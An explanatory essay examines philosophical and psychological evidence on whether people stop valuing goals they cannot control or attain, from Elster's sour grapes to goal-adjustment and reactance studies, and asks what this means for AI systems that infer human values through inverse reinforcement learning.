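# Do people come to value what they can control, and should an AI that learns human values assume so?

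## What does it mean to say that people value what they can control?

People often seem to care most about things they can influence and to lose interest in things they can't. Philosophers have discussed this tendency since antiquity, and psychologists and economists have tried to measure it. AI researchers have a newer reason to ask about it, because some of them want machines to infer what people value from what they do, and people mostly act on things they can influence.

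Someone who has hiked most weekends of their adult life loses much of their mobility, and two years later tells a friend that hiking no longer matters to them. This could mean at least four things. They may want it less than before. They may want it as much as ever but have stopped trying because trying leads nowhere. They may be saying it because wanting something badly and not getting it is hard to live with. Or they may have found something else, such as singing in a choir, that they now think is better than hiking and would still think is better if they regained their mobility. Several of these explanations presumably apply to real people at once, and they may not know which.

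If an operation restored the hiker's legs, we could distinguish some of these possibilities. A hiker who had only stopped trying would soon hike again, while one who had come to value choral singing instead would not. But most people who lose an ability like this never regain it, so researchers must rely on less direct evidence.

### Three claims in one sentence

"People value what they can control" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

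It can mean that people value an outcome more when they can control it. On this reading, the hiker values the summit less because they can no longer get there. The claim is only interesting for ends, the things a person wants for their own sake, because it is easy to explain why means lose their value. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) ties the worth of a means to the difference it makes to something else the person values. A flu vaccination, for example, is worth a great deal to someone very sensitive to flu and almost nothing to someone immune. The same reasoning explains why the hiker sold their walking boots without any special psychological mechanism, so the sale is no sign that the hills have lost their appeal.

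It can also mean that people value control for its own sake. Suppose a friend offers to drive the hiker to a famous viewpoint and the hiker declines. The hiker may no longer care about the view, or may care about it as much as ever but want to pick the route and get there under their own power. Someone could value control highly in this sense and still care just as much as before about things they cannot affect.

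Or it can mean only that the values people can act on are the ones that show in their behaviour. This is a claim about evidence, and it could hold even if control had no effect on what anyone cares about. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a scorpion. He would much rather not have one in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one, so nothing he has done reveals the preference. The hiker's love of the hills may now be hidden in the same way. To an observer who looks only at behaviour, people will then appear to value what they can control, whether or not they do.

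### Ways of measuring value

Researchers who ask whether the hiker still values hiking must choose a measure, and the possible measures capture different things.

| Measure | What a researcher would ask or record | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Rated importance | "How much does hiking matter to you, from 0 to 10?" | A wish to sound, or to feel, at peace with the loss |
| Predicted value | How happy the hiker expects a day in the hills to make them | Poor forecasting |
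| Experienced value | The hiker's mood on an outing, or from day to day | Moods that recover whatever happens |
| Willingness to pay | The most they would give for a day on an adapted trail | Income, and the odds that the day comes off |
| Choice | Whether they go | Whether they can go |

Choice is the most troublesome measure here, because control enters it directly. But the other measures can also disagree widely, as research on illness has shown. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) studied patients with kidney failure who depended on dialysis machines. Earlier work cited in the paper had found that such patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39 for them. The new study sampled people's moods during their daily lives. It found no evidence that the patients were less happy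 than healthy people, and healthy people asked to forecast life on dialysis did not predict this. The patients estimated and recalled their own moods quite accurately, while the healthy people underestimated their own moods.

Failing to find a difference in mood does not show that there is none, and the paper's own wording is that patients had "largely, if not completely" adapted. More importantly for the hiker's case, mood is different from wanting, since a patient can be cheerful most afternoons and still badly want a working kidney. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, ran into this problem when they looked for a measure to guide public policy. A measure based on choice assumes that whatever people choose makes them better off, while one based on happiness avoids that assumption but registers little harm from a serious chronic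 condition once people have adapted to it.

Wanting a thing is also different from liking it. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, draws on work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who found that the two rely on distinct brain processes, so an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, discusses one of the odd results, that a person or animal can like something yet be unwilling to work for it, which could easily be true of the hiker.

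In the brain-imaging experiment in *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions*, participants rated everyday items for both wanting and liking, played a game in which they won half of the items, and then rated everything again. Their wanting fell for the items they had won and stayed about the same for the items they had lost. The experiment therefore gave no sign that missing out on something makes people want it less, though the items were minor ones, such as a box of pick-up sticks, and the second rating came straight after the game.

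The other measures also predict behaviour only in part. *Deploying Experienced Utility in Health Economic Evaluation* (2025) compared how well expected and experienced utility (economists' term for how good something is for a person) predict how people look after their health. Experienced utility was the stronger predictor (standardised coefficient 0.43, against 0.26 for expected utility), but together they accounted for only 37% of the variation in behaviour. A result about rated importance therefore cannot be treated as a result about choice, and when a study reports only "value", it is unclear which of these is meant.

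### Control and attainability

The hiker's injury changed both controllability and attainability. Controllability is how much a person's actions actually affect whether an outcome happens. Attainability is how likely the person is to reach the outcome if they pursue it. The two are easy to confuse because they usually rise and fall together.

Suppose Saturday has a 95% chance of sunshine, and nothing the hiker does can change that. Now suppose the hiker would have a 30% chance of reaching a certain ridge with an off-road handcycle and no chance without it. Reaching the ridge is far less likely than sunshine, but the hiker has far more control over it because using the handcycle raises the chance by 30 percentage points.

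An injury that cuts someone's chance of reaching a summit from 90% to zero removes both attainability and control, so cases like the hiker's cannot show which of the two a person's valuing follows. If it follows attainability, the hiker should go on caring about the sunshine and care little about the ridge. If it follows control, the hiker should go on caring about the ridge and care little about the sunshine. It is also possible that neither changes how much the person values the summit. Anyone who weighs what a goal requires against the chance of reaching it will put less effort into an unlikely goal, without valuing it any less.

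The hiker's perceived control may matter more than their actual control. If nobody has told them about handcycles, they may believe they have no way to reach the ridge when they do. If their values change because of that mistake, the change might not last once they learn that handcycles exist.

### Wish, choice and sour grapes

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separated caring about something from being able to control it by distinguishing wish from choice. People can wish for the impossible, such as immortality, and for things they could never bring about themselves, such as a particular athlete's victory. They can choose only what they think their own efforts could achieve, and he defined choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power". When deliberation runs into an impossibility, he wrote, "we give up the search". Someone who needs money and cannot get it stops looking, but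 he did not say that they stop needing it. He counted what our friends can do for us as in our power, so the hiker might still be able to choose the summit with help from strong and willing friends. Other people can observe choices much more easily than wishes. On Aristotle's account, someone who knew the hiker only through their choices would not learn what the hiker wished for but could not have.

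Epictetus, in *Handbook of Epictetus*, turned the same boundary into advice. He says our opinions, desires and aversions are up to us, while our bodies, possessions, reputations and public offices are not, and a person who desires something that is not up to them is "bound to be unfortunate". He also covers the hiker's case: "Lameness interferes with the limb, not with one's faculty of choice." This demanding advice would be pointless if desires shrank to fit people's powers unaided, so it is some evidence that they often do not. Epictetus draws his line by control, regardless of likelihood, so by his rule a rich man should not set his heart on his fortune even if it is perfectly safe.

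In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster wrote about people who arrive at something like this condition without meaning to. The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this process adaptive preference formation. It produces adaptive preferences, which have shifted to fit the options a person has. The fox's preference is adaptive because he thinks the grapes are sour only as a result of being convinced he will not get them. Elster worried about whether a society should take such preferences at face value, but his account of what they are does not depend on that moral question.

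In an earlier version of the argument, published in Sen and Williams's collection on utilitarianism, Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from two similar responses. He imagined a man passed over for promotion. The man may say that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking because it gets the situation wrong. He may say that the top job is not worth having, which is an adaptive preference because his evaluation has changed. Or he may deliberately reshape his life to enjoy the leisure that a lesser job allows, which Elster called character planning. Similarly, the hiker could decide that the trails have become too crowded to be worth visiting, decide that walking uphill was never much fun, or deliberately try to love the choir.

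Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning, roughly by whether the preference reverses when the circumstances do. If a farm labourer moves to the city and comes to prefer it because he now knows what city life is like, moving him back will not undo the preference. If he has only got used to the city, it will. By this test, a hiker who has discovered that choirs are better would stay with the choir after a cure, while a hiker with an adaptive preference would return to hiking. Elster admitted that the test is imperfect, since addictions can be irreversible too. He more tentatively suggested a second test, that new circumstances may make a person indifferent between options they used to rank but should not reverse the ranking. A hiker who always preferred mountains to coastal paths, but after the injury prefers coastal paths when both are out of reach, probably did not come to that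 preference by reasoning.

The difference between the fox and the Stoic is harder to state than it looks. Elster described adaptation as a causal process that goes on "behind my back", unlike conscious planning. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that planning also has causes, and that people form most of their preferences unconsciously, including the wish for food and sleep, without anything being wrong. For Colburn, a preference is adaptive if it results from covert influence, meaning that its true explanation is one the person is necessarily unaware of. This seems an improvement, but an observer cannot easily check whether a preference meets this condition. Two hikers could give the same answers and spend their weekends in the same way even though only one of them has an adaptive preference.

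### What an AI would have to infer

Value learning means inferring what people care about from their behaviour, choices or answers, so that an AI can act on it. GreaterWrong's *Value Learning* entry traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey, who suggested in 2011 that designers should give an AI a pool of possible goals instead of a single fixed one, and let it shift probability among them as evidence comes in.

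The best-known technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is set by a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how much the agent wants it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from what an agent does and infers the reward function that would explain it. Usually a great many reward functions would explain the same behavior. In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, a man takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. Either he wants anchovies, or he wants tuna and has misread the label.

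Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by asking for a spread of probabilities over reward functions instead of a single answer. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes in this form:

p(r | D) = p(D | r) × p(r) / p(D)

Here r is a candidate reward function and D is the recorded behaviour. The prior, p(r), is how probable the candidate seemed before the behaviour was observed. The likelihood, p(D | r), is how probable that behaviour would be if the candidate were right. As *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, each candidate makes some actions more likely than others, so behaviour can count for or against it. Researchers commonly assume that people tend to pick the better action but sometimes slip, so one odd choice does not rule a candidate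 out. Dividing the product of the prior and the likelihood by p(D) makes the probabilities add up to one and gives the posterior, p(r | D), which is the learner's updated view.

As an invented example, a learner starts out 80% confident, based on the hiker's history, that they love hiking, and then observes a year without a hike. If an able-bodied enthusiast has a 2% chance of such a year and an able-bodied but indifferent person has a 90% chance, the learner's confidence falls to about 8%. After the injury, though, a year without hikes is nearly certain either way, perhaps 99% for the enthusiast and 100% for the indifferent person, so the learner's confidence stays at about 80%. Had it started at 30%, on the assumption that people care less about what they cannot influence, it would have stayed at about 30%. The year's behaviour provides almost no evidence, so the learner's conclusion depends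 almost entirely on the prior its designers chose.

That is the result when the learner knows about the injury. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mostly treats the probability that each action leads to each outcome as fixed while inferring the reward. A learner that still assumes the hiker can walk normally would use the able-bodied figures and conclude, with some confidence, that the hiker no longer likes hiking.

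The remark to the friend is also evidence, but it is fairly likely under all four readings, so it changes their probabilities less than it seems to. The readings call for different help. An assistant that concludes the hiker has only stopped trying should look up handcycles and accessible trails. If the hiker now prefers the choir, those suggestions are a nuisance, and if the hiker is talking themselves into acceptance, they may be cruel. An assistant might also leave the question open and try to widen what the hiker is able to do, which is roughly the goal of maximizing a measure called empowerment. The hiker could then choose whether to go back to the hills.

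## Do people stop valuing what they cannot reach?

The psychologists Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent ran six experiments with 1,304 participants in Norway and the United States to test whether people react to failure as Elster's fox did. Pedersen (2020) gives their summary of the results in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*.

In most of the experiments, participants did a practice round of a cognitive test and then got feedback unrelated to their performance. According to Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, the research team's account, the researchers told a random half that they were in the bottom 20% and the rest that they were in the top 20%. Everyone then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how happy they would be with a score in the top 10% on the real test. One experiment used feedback on academic performance instead.

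People who had received poor feedback expected less happiness from a top score than the other group did. The researchers then gave everyone a top score on the real test, and the two groups were equally happy. Those who had received poor feedback were much happier than they had predicted. The effect appeared in the lab, in the field and online, and two of the experiments were preregistered replications. The last experiment found the same pattern for predicted pride and gratitude.

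So failure lowered how much participants expected to enjoy a top score, but not how much they enjoyed getting one. This is unusual, because people mostly overestimate how strongly future events will affect them. It also means that anyone relying on the participants' predictions would have underestimated how much those who had just failed would enjoy a top score.

The change also looks more like adaptation than learning, because it reversed when circumstances did, which is Elster's criterion for telling the two apart. After poor feedback, participants claimed that the test had little to do with who they were or with their future success. They dropped the claim once they got a top score.

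Equal happiness at the end is weaker evidence of equal value than it seems. A top score is a more pleasant surprise for people who expected to do badly, and that could have offset a real drop in how much they cared. The comparison is also between good and poor feedback, so some of the gap in predictions could come from early success making the prize more appealing. Early success can't explain the whole gap, since the people with poor feedback were wrong about their own later happiness.

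### Low odds or hurt pride?

Poor feedback lowers a person's perceived chance of success, and it also tells them they are bad at something. Sjåstad's team thought the second effect explained the results, because people protect their self-image by deciding that the test doesn't matter. Their evidence was that denying the test's relevance statistically accounted for the lower predictions. The researchers assigned the feedback at random, but they only measured the denial, so this part of the argument is correlational.

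Hou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of current failures on predicted well-being for future success*, varied how threatening failure was. They asked people to estimate weights and quantities, such as the weight of a whale in a picture. They told some participants that the test was a bit of fun, and others that it measured intelligence and would predict their success in life. Then they gave false feedback. Among people who thought the test measured intelligence, those told they had failed predicted well-being of 8.42 out of 10 after a future high score, against 9.50 for those told they had succeeded. Among people who thought it was a bit of fun, the figures were 8.65 and 8.45, and performance had no significant relation to predicted well-being.

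The description of the test mainly raised the predictions of people who succeeded and barely changed those of people who failed, which suggests that sweetening explains more of the gap than souring does. If low odds alone caused souring, the description should have made little difference. The study deserves only light weight, because the paper reports 168 participants in its first experiment but then counts 89 men and 88 women, a total of 177.

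If pride matters this much, the effect may not fully apply to the hiker, whose injury doesn't reflect badly on their ability or character. The hiker may still have other reasons to play down the appeal of the hills, such as the pain of wanting something they can't have.

People high in achievement motivation were the main exception in Sjåstad's experiments. Even after poor feedback, they correctly predicted that a big improvement would bring them joy. Sjåstad described the same exception in an interview about an earlier version of the work, which had about 700 participants (Folkestad, 2017, *Why do we give up so easily?*). It may be that people hold on to what they care about most, which would make sour grapes a poor guide to anyone's deepest values. But highly motivated people may instead have disbelieved the feedback, or thought they could overcome it with effort. In that case the top score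 never seemed out of reach to them, so they had nothing to adapt to.

### Do people also try less hard?

People can say they don't want something and still try to get it. Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2019), in *Sour grapes and sweet victories*, tested whether failure changes what people do as well as what they say. Their 66 hungry participants rated foods before, between and after two rounds in which they decided whether to squeeze a handgrip hard enough to win each food. Some of the targets were beyond the participants' strength. Nobody tasted the foods during the task, so they could not learn that a food was better or worse than they had thought.

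Participants raised their ratings of foods they had chosen to try for. Among those foods, they also rated the ones they won above the ones they lost. Both effects were small, with coefficients of 0.09 for choosing a food and 0.04 for winning it in a regression on standardised ratings. Squeezing harder for a food did not make people like it significantly more.

A well-known statistical problem with experiments like this is that noisy ratings can make it look as if choosing changed a preference. Suppose someone slightly prefers crisps to peanuts but happens to rate them equally at first. They will probably choose the crisps and then rate the crisps higher the second time, even if their preference hasn't changed. To address this, Vinckier and colleagues compared several models of the data. In one, values never changed and ratings only fluctuated. In others, past actions changed later ratings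 but nothing else. In the last, past actions changed an underlying value that also affected later choices and effort. This last model did best, although the researchers estimated that it was right for only about half of the participants.

That is some evidence that the fox would try less hard the next time. It doesn't show that failure made the food less attractive, since winning could equally have made it more attractive. The researchers had a baseline for the decision to try, because they left 30 foods out of the squeezing task in two of the three versions. Compared with those foods, ratings rose for foods people had tried to win and fell for foods they had declined. The researchers reported no such baseline for failure, and the brain-imaging experiment with everyday items had found no drop in wanting after a loss.

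### How a blocked goal loses its importance

A snack or a test score matters little compared with a career, a marriage or a healthy body. The main theory of what happens to goals this important comes from Jochen Brandtstädter and Klaus Rothermund at the University of Trier. *The Life-Course Dynamics of Goal Pursuit and Goal Adjustment* (Brandtstädter and Rothermund, 2002) describes two ways of closing the gap between what a person wants and what they have: changing the situation to fit the goal (assimilation) and changing the goal to fit the situation (accommodation).

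In the first phase, assimilation, the injured hiker does physiotherapy and, if that isn't enough, looks for equipment or asks friends for help. Their attention narrows to the goal, and they are less likely to think of reasons why hiking isn't worth the trouble. Obstacles can even make the goal more attractive for a while, an effect called reactance. This phase lasts longer when the goal is more important and seems more attainable.

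Eventually the extra effort achieves less and less, and the hiker stops believing they will get back to the hills. Accommodation then takes over. The goal comes to mind less often, and attention widens to other things. Thoughts that made hiking attractive become harder to call up, while thoughts that make the present situation look good become easier. In the theory, the goal is linked down to the steps that would achieve it and up to the person's wider identity. When their efforts fail, the person first looks for new steps. If they find none, the upward links weaken and "I'm a hiker" gradually stops being an important part of who they are, which leaves them attention and energy for the choir.

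People stop valuing an unreachable goal more easily when something else can take its place. People may also keep an abstract goal and change what counts as meeting it. An older person who values being intelligent may put less weight on quick thinking and more on experience. An observer who recorded only how much the person valued quick thinking would wrongly conclude that they had stopped valuing intelligence.

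Brandtstädter and Rothermund also argue that nobody can do this by deciding to. A person can weigh the pros and cons of giving up, but if they resolve to drop the goal, the pros and cons must already have started to look different to them, so the decision is a result of accommodation, not its cause. They allow that people can make the change more likely by indirect means, as the hiker might by putting the maps in the attic. They support their argument with some clinical and everyday observation, but they don't offer an experiment in which people try to devalue something on command and fail. If the argument is right, people can do what Epictetus asked only indirectly, and the same goes for Elster's character planning.

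### The evidence from adult life

The theory began with a correlation in the Trier surveys, in which people rated how important various goals were to them and how far they felt from reaching each one. For most goals, the further away people felt, the less important they said the goal was. Changes over time showed a similar pattern. Accommodation would produce these results, but they could also arise because people work harder at what they care about and so end up closer to it.

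Brandtstädter and Rothermund also predicted that, if devaluing distant goals protects people from misery, the correlation would be weaker in people who are more depressed, because they have failed to let go. It was weaker for most goals, which supports the idea a little. But the more mundane explanation can also account for this result. Depression reduces people's energy, so a depressed person may care a great deal about a goal and make no progress towards it.

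The best-known data come from an eight-year study of 735 adults from an urban area of south-western Germany, who were aged 30 to 59 when it began in 1983. Participants rated the importance of 17 goals, such as physical fitness and satisfying friendships, and their control over each. In an analysis published in 1994, people who lost control over a goal tended to keep more of their general sense of control if they had also come to rate that goal as less important. This held for most of the 17 goals, and the researchers found it again in a separate group of people aged 54 to 78.

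An example shows why this could happen. Suppose someone's general sense of control is the average of their control over each goal, weighted by how much the goal matters to them. They start with 8 out of 10 for both fitness and friendship, and then their control over fitness falls to 2. If both goals still matter equally, the average drops from 8 to 5. If fitness now matters half as much as friendship, the average drops only to 6, and if fitness no longer matters at all, it stays at 8. This may explain why older people report about as much control over their lives as younger people, even though they have lost a good deal of control.

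The finding concerns what happens to people who downgrade a goal, and it doesn't show how often losing control leads people to downgrade one. The loss of control and the downgrading took place over the same eight years, so the data can't establish which came first. People who lost interest in fitness, for example, might have exercised less and so lost control over it.

Brandtstädter and Rothermund also tested attention by having 78 psychology students solve anagrams surrounded by irrelevant words on a screen. Some students then got letter strings that could not form a word. At first, these students remembered fewer of the irrelevant words than before, as if they were concentrating harder. As they lost confidence that they could solve the anagrams, they remembered more. This fits the claim that attention narrows and then widens when a goal is blocked, but the experiment doesn't show whether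 the students cared any less about solving anagrams.

The interviews are ambiguous in a similar way. A 73-year-old woman told the researchers, "Things that I can't change—I don't worry about them as much." She may value those things less, or she may value them as much as ever but have stopped dwelling on them. The second change would be good for her, and in an interview it would look much the same as the first.

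### Letting go of a goal and ceasing to care

If people devalue what they can't control, those who feel less in control should be more likely to give up goals. In *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,421 effect sizes from 235 studies of how people adjust their goals. They sorted possible predictors of adjustment into categories. The agency categories cover beliefs about control and resources such as time and money. Goal-inhibiting factors make a goal less desirable or less attainable, while goal-enhancing factors, such as pursuing a goal for one's own reasons, help a person pursue it.

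| Predictor | Correlation with giving up a goal (95% interval) | Correlation with taking up a new one (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Factors that increase agency | 0.007 (−0.107 to 0.120) | 0.221 (0.014 to 0.436) |
| Factors that reduce agency | 0.090 (−0.149 to 0.330) | 0.017 (−0.263 to 0.297) |
| Goal-inhibiting factors | 0.136 (0.048 to 0.227) | 0.111 (0.026 to 0.198) |
| Goal-enhancing factors | −0.127 (−0.208 to −0.048) | 0.196 (0.134 to 0.263) |

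Neither factors that increase agency nor factors that reduce it predicted giving up on goals. For factors that increase agency, the interval is narrow enough to make a strong relationship unlikely. For factors that reduce it, the estimate rests on only six effect sizes, and the data are compatible with a correlation as high as 0.33. Agency was associated with taking up new goals, but that result is not among those that held when Riddell and colleagues kept only longitudinal and experimental studies.

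This counts against a simple version of the claim that people let go of what they can't control. It may count less against accommodation theory, because the agency categories combine things that could have opposite effects. Confidence in their control tends to make people persist, but money and free time give them more alternatives, which might make it easier to let go.

Riddell and colleagues rated the overall quality of the evidence as low to moderate. Most of the studies were cross-sectional, meaning they measured everything at one time. Results varied widely between studies, and there were signs that studies with unwelcome results had gone unpublished.

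The studies also have a measurement problem. About 64% of the effects for giving up came from one questionnaire, the Goal Adjustment Scale, on which people report how readily they let go of goals. A person may find it easy to stop trying and still think the goal worthwhile. *You have to let go sometimes* (Kappes and Schattke, 2022) reviews research on this difference. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, over a quarter of the people in one survey had stopped pursuing a goal or were unsure whether they would continue, yet participants said they still cared about their goals. Psychologists call a goal "frozen" when someone has stopped working towards it but remains attached to it. In work by Hubley and Scholer discussed in the review, people with a larger share of frozen goals reported more stress, anxiety and depression.

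Learned helplessness is the most famous case of giving up action. In the classic experiments, animals received electric shocks they could not stop, and many later failed to escape from shocks they could easily have escaped. Presumably they still minded the shocks. Brandtstädter and Rothermund treat feelings of helplessness and depression in people as signs that someone is still committed to a blocked goal. On their account, a person who had stopped valuing the goal would have no reason to feel helpless.

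Even here, value may change somewhat. Long exposure to uncontrollable pain makes animals less sensitive to pain, and the effect disappears when researchers give them a drug that blocks the body's own opiates. An animal that sits through a shock may have given up on escaping, but the shock may also hurt it less. Brandtstädter and Rothermund interpret this numbing as a basic form of accommodation, but they leave open whether anything like it happens when a person gives up on a career.

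### Which falls first, the odds or the value?

People often go through a period of doubt between trying and giving up. In *The Struggle of Giving Up Personal Goals*, Brandstätter, Herrmann and Schüler call this an action crisis, in which setbacks have piled up and the person is torn between carrying on and letting go. (Veronika Brandstätter of Zurich is easily confused with Brandtstädter of Trier.) In Riddell and colleagues' analysis, action crises correlated at 0.36 with giving up, a much higher correlation than for either of the agency categories.

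The order of events matters because a person who stops wanting a degree may stop studying, which makes the degree less attainable. Value and attainability would then both fall, but value would fall first. Two longitudinal studies followed 364 participants working towards a university degree. When the degree seemed less attainable, people were more likely to go deeper into crisis later, but finding it less desirable did not predict a deeper crisis. The crisis then predicted a fall in both how desirable and how attainable the degree seemed.

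This is roughly the order that accommodation theory requires, with people doubting their chances before they come to value the goal less. But the evidence is observational, so the doubts may not cause the loss of value. A student who is failing statistics may also be finding out that statistics is dull, and could value the degree less for that reason rather than because it seems out of reach.

Kappes and Schattke add that a fall in a goal's desirability during a crisis tends to go with better well-being. Devaluing a goal therefore looks useful, whether or not it reflects the goal's worth correctly. They also describe an older account by the psychologist Eric Klinger, in which people who face an obstacle first try harder and want the goal more, then become angry, then sad, and finally recover and commit to something new. If Klinger was right, a researcher who measured the hiker's love of hiking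 in the first month could get the opposite answer from one who measured it two years later.

### Cause, correlation and control

Researchers can't ethically take away people's mobility at random to see whether they come to value hiking less. The closest study in Kappes and Schattke's review is an experiment by Mayer and Freund in which people had two goals but not enough time for both. Some had to set one goal aside temporarily, and others had to give it up permanently. Both groups came to value that goal less, and the drop was larger among people who could not return to it. Because the researchers decided which group could return, the larger drop is good evidence that permanently closing off an option can lower its value.

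Some people who could return chose not to. They had come to value the goal less, by about as much as people who had no choice, while those who did return had devalued it only slightly. This is harder to interpret because people chose their own group, and those who returned had started out with a smaller difference in value between the two goals.

There is causal evidence that failure lowers predicted happiness and that permanently losing an option makes people value it less, at least for the modest goals researchers can manipulate. For the goals people organise their lives around, the evidence is correlational. It is consistent with accommodation but doesn't rule out other explanations.

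Even the experiments mostly changed attainability and perceived control together. A person who hears that they scored in the bottom 20% learns that a top score is unlikely and that their own efforts may not be enough to get it. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, 2002) came closer to separating the two by studying outcomes that people were not responsible for. Before the Bush–Gore presidential election, they surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans and varied how likely each candidate seemed to win. In this study and a second one, people found an outcome more desirable when it seemed more likely and less desirable when it seemed less likely, but only if they had a stake in it.

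A single voter has almost no control over who becomes president, so a change in control can't explain the result. This suggests that at least some of what looks like valuing what we can control is really valuing what is likely to happen. The effect also depended on people having a stake in the outcome, which is hard to reconcile with Sjåstad's finding that the most motivated people were the least affected. Perhaps people rationalise an outcome only when they care about it, but stop doing so when they care too much.

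Control and likelihood might even have opposite effects on what people value. *Should We Really Be Afraid of “Weakness”?*, a paper on the effects of describing something as a weakness in feedback, suggests that people may value improvement less if they don't expect to improve, but more if they feel they have little control. This is a hypothesis without data. Testing it would require an experiment that holds the odds of success fixed and changes only how much the outcome depends on the person's own actions. None of the sour-grape experiments did this.

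## When does valuing ignore control or run against it?

*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) describes an experiment, published by Jack Brehm and colleagues in 1966, in which participants rated a record as much more desirable once they knew they could not choose it as a gift and would have to take a different one. If people valued things in proportion to their control over them, the participants would have wanted the record less.

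Brehm called this reactance and explained it as a defence of threatened freedom. In his theory, people only defend freedoms they know about and think they can exercise. The theory predicts that a hiker who has walked a moor for twenty years will want it more once the landowner fences it off, while someone who always thought the moor was private will not, even though both now have the same access. The effect depends on how much control people have compared with what they expected, so their present level of control does not predict how much they want the moor.

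### Threatened options

Something like this seems to happen outside the laboratory. Dade County in Florida banned detergents containing phosphates in 1972, and people began to smuggle them in from neighbouring counties. The marketing researcher Michael Mazis asked residents of Miami, where the ban applied, and of Tampa, where it did not, how well phosphate detergents cleaned clothes. *Counterfinality*, a paper on why people think better of means that have drawbacks, reports that Miami residents rated them more highly. But they may have been judging from experience, since many of them had presumably switched to other detergents and could have found that those cleaned less well.

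Most recent work on reactance is about persuasion. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, compared messages that strongly threaten people's freedom with gentler versions. The stronger wording was associated with more reactance (a correlation of 0.20), more anger (0.21) and more negative thoughts (0.17). Framing a choice in terms of gains or losses made no significant difference. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants, and its results broadly fitted the theory but varied a good deal between studies. These correlations are small, and they are only indirect evidence about valuing, because an anti-smoking poster can annoy a smoker without making them want a cigarette more.

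Ab Litt, Uzma Khan and Baba Shiv addressed the question more directly in *Lusting while loathing* (2010), because they measured wanting and liking separately. As Rigoglioso (2009) describes the study, participants solved puzzles to win a gift, and the researchers told them at random whether they had done well enough to get it. Those who lost were willing to pay more for the gift than those who won. The losers then tried again, and all of them won. When the researchers offered to swap the gift for something of equal value, more of the initial losers than of the initial winners accepted. According to a trade-press summary, MarketingProfs' *Beware the danger of strategic shortages*, the gap in willingness to pay was 43%, and only 22% of the initial losers kept the gift.

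The first half of this result is less striking than it looks, because the winners already had the gift or knew they were about to get it, and most people would pay less for a second one. In the brain-imaging experiment with everyday items, winning alone reduced wanting, and that effect would produce the same gap without any reactance.

The swaps are harder to explain that way, since by then everyone had the gift. Their results are also the opposite of those in Sjåstad's experiments, in which failure lowered the happiness people expected from success but not the happiness they felt. Perhaps a gift that people once failed to win reminds them of the failure, while a top score makes up for it. *Love Denied*, a set of four studies of consumers who suddenly lose the chance to get something they care about emotionally, found the same split between wanting and liking. When people came to see the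 refusal as fair, their liking recovered but the extra wanting stayed.

### Wanting more before wanting less

Reactance and sour grapes could both be right if they happen at different times, as in the cycle Klinger proposed in 1975. Kappes and Schattke note that Klinger used the term "invigoration" for the first phase, in which effort and wanting rise together. In the same year, Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm offered a similar sequence to reconcile reactance with learned helplessness. On their account, people who expect control respond to a first setback by trying harder and wanting the outcome more. If the setbacks continue, they stop expecting control and then stop trying. Wortman and Brehm also predicted that a more important outcome would make both the early resistance and the later helplessness stronger.

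The late phase, giving up, has more evidence than the early phase, invigoration. In the studies that Riddell and colleagues gathered, negative feedback about a goal was associated with giving it up, whereas a surge of invigoration should have made people cling to it. But most of those studies were cross-sectional and could easily miss a surge that lasted a week.

*Inducing and blocking the goal to belong in an experimental setting* (Rühs, Greve and Kappes, 2022) followed a single goal from its creation to its loss. The researchers put people into small anonymous groups online, had them chat about what they had in common, and then had them play Cyberball, a virtual ball-tossing game in which a program controls the other players. In a second game, the program stopped throwing the ball to half of the participants. All 180 participants then did simple tasks alone for some time. Exclusion made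 belonging to the group seem less attainable and less desirable. During the solitary tasks, belonging became even less desirable, while people's well-being largely recovered.

Klinger's first phase does not appear in these results. It might have come and gone during the game, before anyone filled in a questionnaire. Excluded players could also only wait for the ball, so they had no way to try harder. And they had just learned something unpleasant about the group, which is a good reason to want to belong to it less. Rühs and colleagues assumed that the goal would matter only moderately to people, and a rise in wanting may need a goal people will fight for.

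Wanting can also keep growing for longer than a game lasts. Chicago Booth's *Dispelling a common marketing mistake* describes an experiment by Xianchi Dai and Ayelet Fishbach in which people gave up Facebook for three days. Those asked to try rivals such as Instagram missed Facebook less over time, while the others missed it more. So time alone may not make people want something less. This fits Brandtstädter and Rothermund's view that people let go of a goal more easily when something can take its place. However, everyone in the experiment knew they could have Facebook back on the fourth day.

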